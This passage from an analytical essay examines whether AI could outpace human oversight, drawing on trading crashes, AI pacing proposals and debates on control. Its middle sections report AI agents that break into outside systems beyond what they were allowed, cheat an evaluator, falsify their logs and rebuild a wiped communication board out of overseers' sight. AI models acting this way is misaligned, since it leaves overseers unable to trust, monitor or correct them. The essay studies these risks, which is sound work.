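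Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell during the crash. They traded as they had on the previous three days, but in conditions where this no longer kept the market stable. Part of the episode was also slow enough for people to intervene. The sale ran for 13 minutes before the pause, so anyone who recognized that the order was causing the problem would have had time to cancel it.

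### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a rule fixed in advance that halts trading automatically when prices move too far. In 2010 the US already had one for the whole stock market, but it required a 10% fall. By the SEC's figures, the Dow Jones index was down 3.9% at 2:42 and then lost another 573 points, for a total fall of about 9%, so the circuit breaker was not triggered.

Within weeks, regulators introduced five-minute pauses for individual stocks that moved 10% in five minutes. They later replaced these with moving limits on a stock's trading price, and lowered the first threshold for a market-wide halt to 7%. Market-wide halts occurred on four days in March 2020. The futures exchange still uses its automatic pauses. According to the brokerage Interactive Brokers, they took effect several times on April 9, 2025, when a tariff announcement caused large price movements.

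Halts also have drawbacks. On August 24, 2015, the new rules for individual securities triggered almost 1,300 halts. Investors then struggled to value funds that held the halted stocks, which probably made some of the funds' price swings worse.

### Faster swings and a larger loss

"Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time" (2013), by Neil Johnson and colleagues, counted 18,520 smaller flash crashes and spikes in US stocks between 2006 and 2011. In each, the price moved by more than 0.8% in under 1.5 seconds. This is about 14 per trading day. For comparison, they note that a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds just to realize that the king is in check.

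These swings were too fast for people to manage, but speed may not have caused them. Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon (2012) blamed similar events largely on market rules and a type of order that lets a trader buy or sell on one exchange without waiting for better prices elsewhere. The swings happened an average of 14 times a day and most did little lasting damage, so events too fast for people to control can be common without being dangerous.

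Knight Capital's loss in 2012 was much more serious, though it unfolded more slowly. In late July, the trading firm began installing new software on its eight servers, but it missed one. On August 1, customer orders that reached this server activated old code, which kept sending orders without recognizing that they had been filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute, and outside investors had to rescue it.

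Knight's engineers were able to act within minutes, but understanding the fault took them longer. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Engineers later removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which made the losses worse. Measurements of human reaction time, like the grandmaster's 0.65 seconds, can therefore greatly underestimate how long people need to respond correctly.

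### From trading to AI

Grace and Young don't mention flash crashes in their pages on the speed argument, but other writers on AI do. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom uses the 2010 crash to show how simple programs can interact in ways that nobody expected. He also points out that an automatic pause in futures trading helped to end the crash, because its designers had foreseen events too quick for people to handle. He sees this as a reason to build in automatic safety measures in advance instead of relying on human supervisors to react.

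In *Army of None* (2018), the defense analyst Paul Scharre extends the comparison to weapons. He describes a "flash war," in which opposing armies' autonomous systems respond to each other and escalate the conflict before commanders can intervene. A stock exchange can halt all its traders at once and cancel trades afterward, but no one can halt both armies that way or undo a missile strike. Wiener had this kind of case in mind, where the action is irrevocable as well as fast.

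The 2010 crash supports premise 2, because automated trading outpaced the people responsible for it and produced a result nobody wanted. The crash is weaker evidence that people then lose control of the outcome. A rule people had written in advance stopped the fall in the E-mini within five seconds, and most prices recovered in under half an hour. Nasdaq said it would cancel trades more than 60% away from the market price, though a sale at half price would stand. An earlier human choice therefore played a large part in the outcome, whereas premise 3 is that human choice could come to play almost none.

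How far this reassurance extends to AI depends on what made the pause possible. Exchanges can measure prices continuously and agree on what counts as an abnormal move, and they had long experience of crashes. A five-second pause also disrupts trading very little. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites trading halts as a model for AI because people set the threshold "when everyone was calm". It proposes that each laboratory publish how long it takes to build and how long it takes to check, and state where its limit lies. These figures could show that checking is falling behind. But each laboratory would report its own figures, whereas prices come from the market, and AI companies have no shared exchange that can stop them all.

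Another weakness of the comparison is that the programs of 2010 were simple. The selling program followed one fixed rule and would not have tried to get around a trading halt, although the AI Incident Database lists the crash as an AI incident.

### A slower failure

In a more recent incident, AI agents did get around restrictions. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September 2026 brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, examines events at OpenAI between May and July of that year. Without a human directing the individual steps, AI agents in the company's cybersecurity training and evaluations gained unauthorized access to parts of its systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

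Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing the panel, report that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorized traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. That took them about two months, even though OpenAI had more expertise in AI than almost any other company. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, also reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

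Speed was not the main cause. Two months is plenty of time to investigate strange traffic, and doing so in May might have prevented much of what followed. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (2026) that the panel treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel concedes that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked and adds that safeguards are falling behind capabilities. But it is more concerned that training can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do, which it says is "not only a question of speed".

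Even so, the incident is useful evidence about response time. If capable engineers can take two months to understand an unfamiliar problem, even events that unfold over weeks can be too fast for them to respond in time. A problem that doubled every week would grow 256-fold in eight weeks, although nothing suggests that this one did.

Bad goals can also make the speed problem worse, because people take longer to notice a problem when an AI system conceals it. For example, agents at OpenAI cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. When the company wiped a message board the agents had been using to communicate, they built a new one within days of evaluations restarting.

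## Whether oversight can keep up, and whether losing it would be catastrophic

AI could shorten the time people take to respond. AI Impacts lists as a key objection to the speed argument that AI will probably speed up the work of detecting and responding to risks, as well as the processes that create new ones. If both sped up equally, people would not lose any control.

### Faster responses

In the earlier example, a problem doubles every week and grows 16-fold during a four-week response. Suppose noticing, understanding, deciding and acting each take one of those weeks. If AI makes noticing and understanding almost instant, the response takes two weeks and the problem only quadruples. But if AI also makes the problem grow four times as fast, it doubles eight times in those two weeks and grows 256-fold. To limit the growth to 16-fold, people would have to decide and act in one week instead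 of two.

AI probably helps oversight most by detecting problems. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into outside systems, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three incidents of unauthorized access, and later a fourth, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. At ten minutes per transcript, one person working full time would need about twelve years to read that many. But a fast scan helps only once someone decides to run it, and Anthropic ran this one after a competitor's disclosure.

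In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that very capable AI advisers might help significantly, but think human thought and fixed schedules would remain bottlenecks. Institutions also learn by trial and error over decades, which would be much too slow. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree.

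MacAskill and Moorhouse add that some decisions will come before AI is trustworthy enough to help with them, and that others will work only if they are made early. Their example is an agreement to share power after AI surpasses people, which is presumably easier to reach while nobody knows who will come out ahead.

They think people could respond faster, though. They want people to build AI tools for forecasting, negotiation and advice now, remove rules that needlessly stop governments from using AI, and learn about the coming decisions in advance. But a court hearing takes time because both sides get to speak, and a public consultation takes time because people have to read the proposal. Cutting these delays would speed up the response by removing some of the human participation that the speed argument is meant to protect.

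### When AI does the overseeing

People could avoid the bottleneck by letting AI decide and act as well. The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in "Control Inversion" (2025) that they would then no longer have meaningful control. For Aguirre, meaningful control over an AI system requires people to be able to understand it, change its goals, limit its behavior, override its decisions and shut it down. He thinks this is unattainable with superintelligent AI, even if it were perfectly aligned with human wishes, because the differences in speed, complexity and depth of thought would make control impossible or meaningless. If a system worked fifty times as fast as a person, someone overseeing it would wake from eight hours of sleep to 400 hours of new work, which is ten weeks of a full-time job.

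People fall behind if they insist on checking everything themselves, but if AI does the checking, human choice may shrink even while events stay safe. For example, an AI monitor might block a thousand dangerous actions a day while its supervisors read a weekly summary. Premise 3, that human choice could become negligible, would then be largely true without a disaster having occurred.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) partly answers the worry that AI could make events too fast for humans to steer. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people can lose control at a lower level and keep it at a higher one, so they don't necessarily need direct control over AI to keep control of what they care about. A taxi passenger, for example, decides where to go without touching the steering wheel.

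The passenger does need to be able to change the destination and to notice if the taxi is going the wrong way. Chin and colleagues likewise require that people be able to reset their goals and that whatever they rely on senses its surroundings accurately. Both become harder to guarantee when AI writes the only reports that people have time to read. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the OpenAI agents that cheated their evaluator also falsified their own activity logs. An AI monitor that relied on those logs would have been wrong, however fast it worked.

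So the argument depends on whether people can trust the AI that does the overseeing. If they can, speed is much less dangerous, although they may still regret having so little to decide. Otherwise, they must rely on advisers they can't check, which is the position the inferiority argument describes. Speed also makes trust harder to establish, because a developer may replace a model before people have learned what it does under pressure.

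### Slowing the change

The other option is to slow down AI development. In July 2026, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to the programmer Simon Willison. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) made a similar case that September. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow how quickly AI improves so that "risk prevention has time to keep up", for two reasons. He says AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. And although the OpenAI agents did little damage, he thinks an equally misaligned but more capable group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, perhaps within 6 to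 12 months.

Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers wouldn't have known what to do with the extra time. Trying to learn about dangerous AI from the models of that period would have been like trying to learn about human psychology from bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can learn from them. He believes an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the risk. His argument is close to the speed argument, but the main danger in it is misaligned AI.

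His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check how it trains its models and whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
2. AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
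3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, with ways to verify compliance.

Other AI leaders endorsed the idea within hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that pacing was needed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, the proposal was just a bid to shape regulation in their favor, or an election-season trick.

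In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation, including a "speed limit" on AI improving itself. Developers would have to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait, which could grow over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also delayed its next model by six weeks and moved more than 100 employees to safety work.

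A two-week wait per model generation would gain very little time. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that humans lose control of AI after six more generations and that no progress happens during the waits. The policy would then gain 6 × 14 = 84 days. On the same assumptions, the proposed legal minimum would gain 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra time Amodei hoped for in September. Each wait under the legal minimum would also roughly cover the two months OpenAI's engineers needed to understand the 2026 incident, whereas a 14-day wait would not.

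Häggström wants AI companies to stop altogether. He compares them to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says that slowing to 50 km/h isn't enough. The lower speed would save a driver who can see 50 meters ahead, but not one who can see only 5. Whether a partial slowdown is worthwhile therefore depends on how early people can detect dangerous AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also doubts Amodei's view that competent management and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable.

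### Obstacles to slowing down

A company that slows down alone may lose its position without making the world much safer. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that an AI company can slow only its own work, not its competitors'. Investors add to the pressure not to slow down. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite one estimate that Anthropic made agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026, much of it committed years ahead.

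In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees with Amodei that competition makes the risks worse, but doesn't think the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he criticizes Amodei's comparison of outside evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. He argues that banks listen to supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties. That seems a good objection to the September plan, and Amodei's later call for legislation partly answers it.

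Amodei accepts that competition with China also limits the plan, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if US companies slowed down by more than their lead allows. Leavy (2026) objects to the plan in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. China has called the proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei answers that the US has other ways to hold China back and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions.

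Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination. He also asks why we should assume the US would still control AI that is powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances. This second question matters a great deal for the speed argument, because a country that wins the race by moving faster than its own government can follow may not gain much control.

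Antitrust law could also be an obstacle, because it generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. Amodei says only that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. A law that imposed the same waiting period on every company would largely avoid this problem, since the companies wouldn't have to agree among themselves.

Finally, a slowdown would delay AI's benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and a year's delay in medical progress would mean similar losses for other families. Amodei rejects a complete pause partly for this reason. But a permanent catastrophe would destroy the benefits, most of which a delay would only postpone, so even a fairly small reduction in the risk could justify a short delay.

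### Time to build and time to check

Rosenbacke and colleagues want laboratories to publish build and check times, which could help to determine how long a wait is long enough. Time to build runs from the start of training until the system is ready for release. Time to check is how long an independent team with full access needs to complete a review whose contents it decided beforehand. The review covers what the system can now do, what people can no longer trust it with, and what remains unexplained.

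Suppose a laboratory finishes a new generation of AI every four months, and each review takes six. If one team reviews the generations in order, it finishes reviewing the sixth generation 16 months after that generation was ready, when four newer ones exist. Two teams taking turns would stop the backlog from growing, but each review would still end two months after the next generation was ready.

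Rosenbacke and colleagues worry about "review debt", which builds up when a laboratory trains or releases a new generation before anyone has resolved the important questions about the previous one. They don't claim that checking must be faster than building, but they want each laboratory to announce in advance which checks it must complete before taking the next step. The figures are a warning sign and don't measure safety, since a quick review can catch the main problem that a long one misses. A laboratory could also cheat by starting the building clock late or making the review too narrow.

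Rosenbacke and colleagues think a laboratory could start publishing without waiting for its competitors, because publication alone doesn't force it to slow down. Stopping a laboratory that exceeds its limit requires an outsider who has the authority to do so and is willing to use it. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had expressed concerns for years, but it never used its strongest powers, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend.

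### Whether a future without human steering would be bad

Even if oversight can't keep up, the speed argument depends on premise 4, that the future will probably be bad by human standards if people no longer help choose it. AI Impacts notes that it is unclear whether intentional steering plays a large role in whether civilizations survive. For example, humanity survived the Industrial Revolution even though nobody planned it.

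There are exceptions, such as the Cuban missile crisis, when a few people's decisions may have prevented a nuclear war, and AI could speed up other decisions of this kind. Human involvement can also protect people when nobody is steering. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers, so both have some reason to keep people alive and reasonably content. Chin and colleagues summarize work by Jan Kulveit and others on how the economy, culture and states could gradually stop serving human preferences as AI spreads. If AI replaces the people these institutions depend on, humanity's record of surviving without a plan is less reassuring.

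A related objection is that people can't lose control of the future because they don't have it now. *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)* describes humanity as "a weird mess of conflicting incentives" that nobody really controls. That is true of humanity as a whole, but control comes in degrees. Voters can remove a government, and a regulator can withdraw a dangerous drug. People would lose a great deal if such powers stopped working.

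The same distinction weakens the speed argument. The evidence about markets and AI companies shows that people have *less* control when events speed up, while premise 4 concerns a future in which they have almost *none*. A commenter who replied to the researcher suggests how the first could lead to the second. A company's board insists that its chief executive consult an AI system. Whenever the executive overrules it and turns out to be wrong, shareholders trust the AI more, and competition makes this hard to reverse. This is plausible, but it would take many decisions and years, so people would have some time to notice.

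The researcher also objects that people always take part in choosing the future, if only by designing the AI. But designing a system once is different from staying involved. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an AI agent as a one-time instruction that keeps running after the person who gave it has moved on, without storing the purpose behind it. They propose that every agent have a named owner and an expiry date, so that it stops unless someone renews it. Such a rule could make design part of a continuing choice; otherwise, a few designers would have chosen for everyone else, including people not yet born.

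AI Impacts also objects that a claim that something might destroy humanity needs strong support, because such an event would be extremely rare. *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 300,000 years, which is good evidence that ordinary disasters rarely come close to killing everyone, but much weaker evidence about a new technology. The objection is strongest against predictions of extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people live in many places and circumstances, so an argument for extinction has to explain why intervention and adaptation would fail everywhere. A permanent loss of influence wouldn't have to kill anyone, but an argument for it would have to explain why people could never regain their influence.

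Another objection from AI Impacts is that the speed argument seems to support worrying about a wide range of technologies. Railways, the telegraph and the internet all sped up events, and people adapted. One could answer that AI can make decisions that those technologies left to people, and that it might speed up most other technologies at once. That difference is relevant, but it means that the argument also depends on what AI can do in place of people, because speed alone doesn't tell us which technologies are dangerous.

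### From lost control to lasting harm

A catastrophe is existential only if people can't recover from it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegating decisions to AI doesn't by itself permanently disempower people, because they may still be able to change their minds and replace the system.

Even if AI improves faster than oversight, catastrophe does not necessarily follow. Sienicki and Sienicki define a "capability-control gap" as AI's capabilities minus people's capacity to understand, monitor, limit and interrupt what it does. The gap widens if capabilities grow faster than control, but the safeguards may have started with plenty of margin, and even a gap that stays the same may already be unsafe. The speed argument therefore needs a further premise to show that losing control would lead to permanent harm.

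Misaligned AI is the most familiar way that losing oversight could cause lasting harm. If an AI system works against people's interests and resists correction, a few weeks' delay may give it time to copy itself or gain resources, after which people may be unable to stop it. The harm would then last because the AI maintains it. Speed makes this failure more likely by leaving people less time to intervene.

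A destructive technology could do permanent harm without misaligned AI. If AI helps people develop a new biological weapon in months and a defense takes years, there would be no defense against it for most of that time. The same AI might speed up the defense, but vaccines also need factories, trials and people willing to take them. Even a terrible attack could leave enough survivors to rebuild, so anyone who argues that the harm would be permanent has to explain why this attack would not.

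The risk of making an irreversible decision in haste depends most directly on speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect rapid progress to force decisions about who controls very powerful AI, what rights digital minds should have and who may claim resources in space. People could get these decisions wrong even if AI behaved well and no new weapons appeared, because they had weeks to settle questions that needed decades. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that people can control an irreversible decision only until its consequences become irreversible, so understanding it better afterwards doesn't help. A government that has to decide quickly can sometimes add a sunset clause, which makes the decision lapse unless someone renews it. That works for a law about mining rights on the Moon, but not for a decision that gives someone enough power to cancel the clause.
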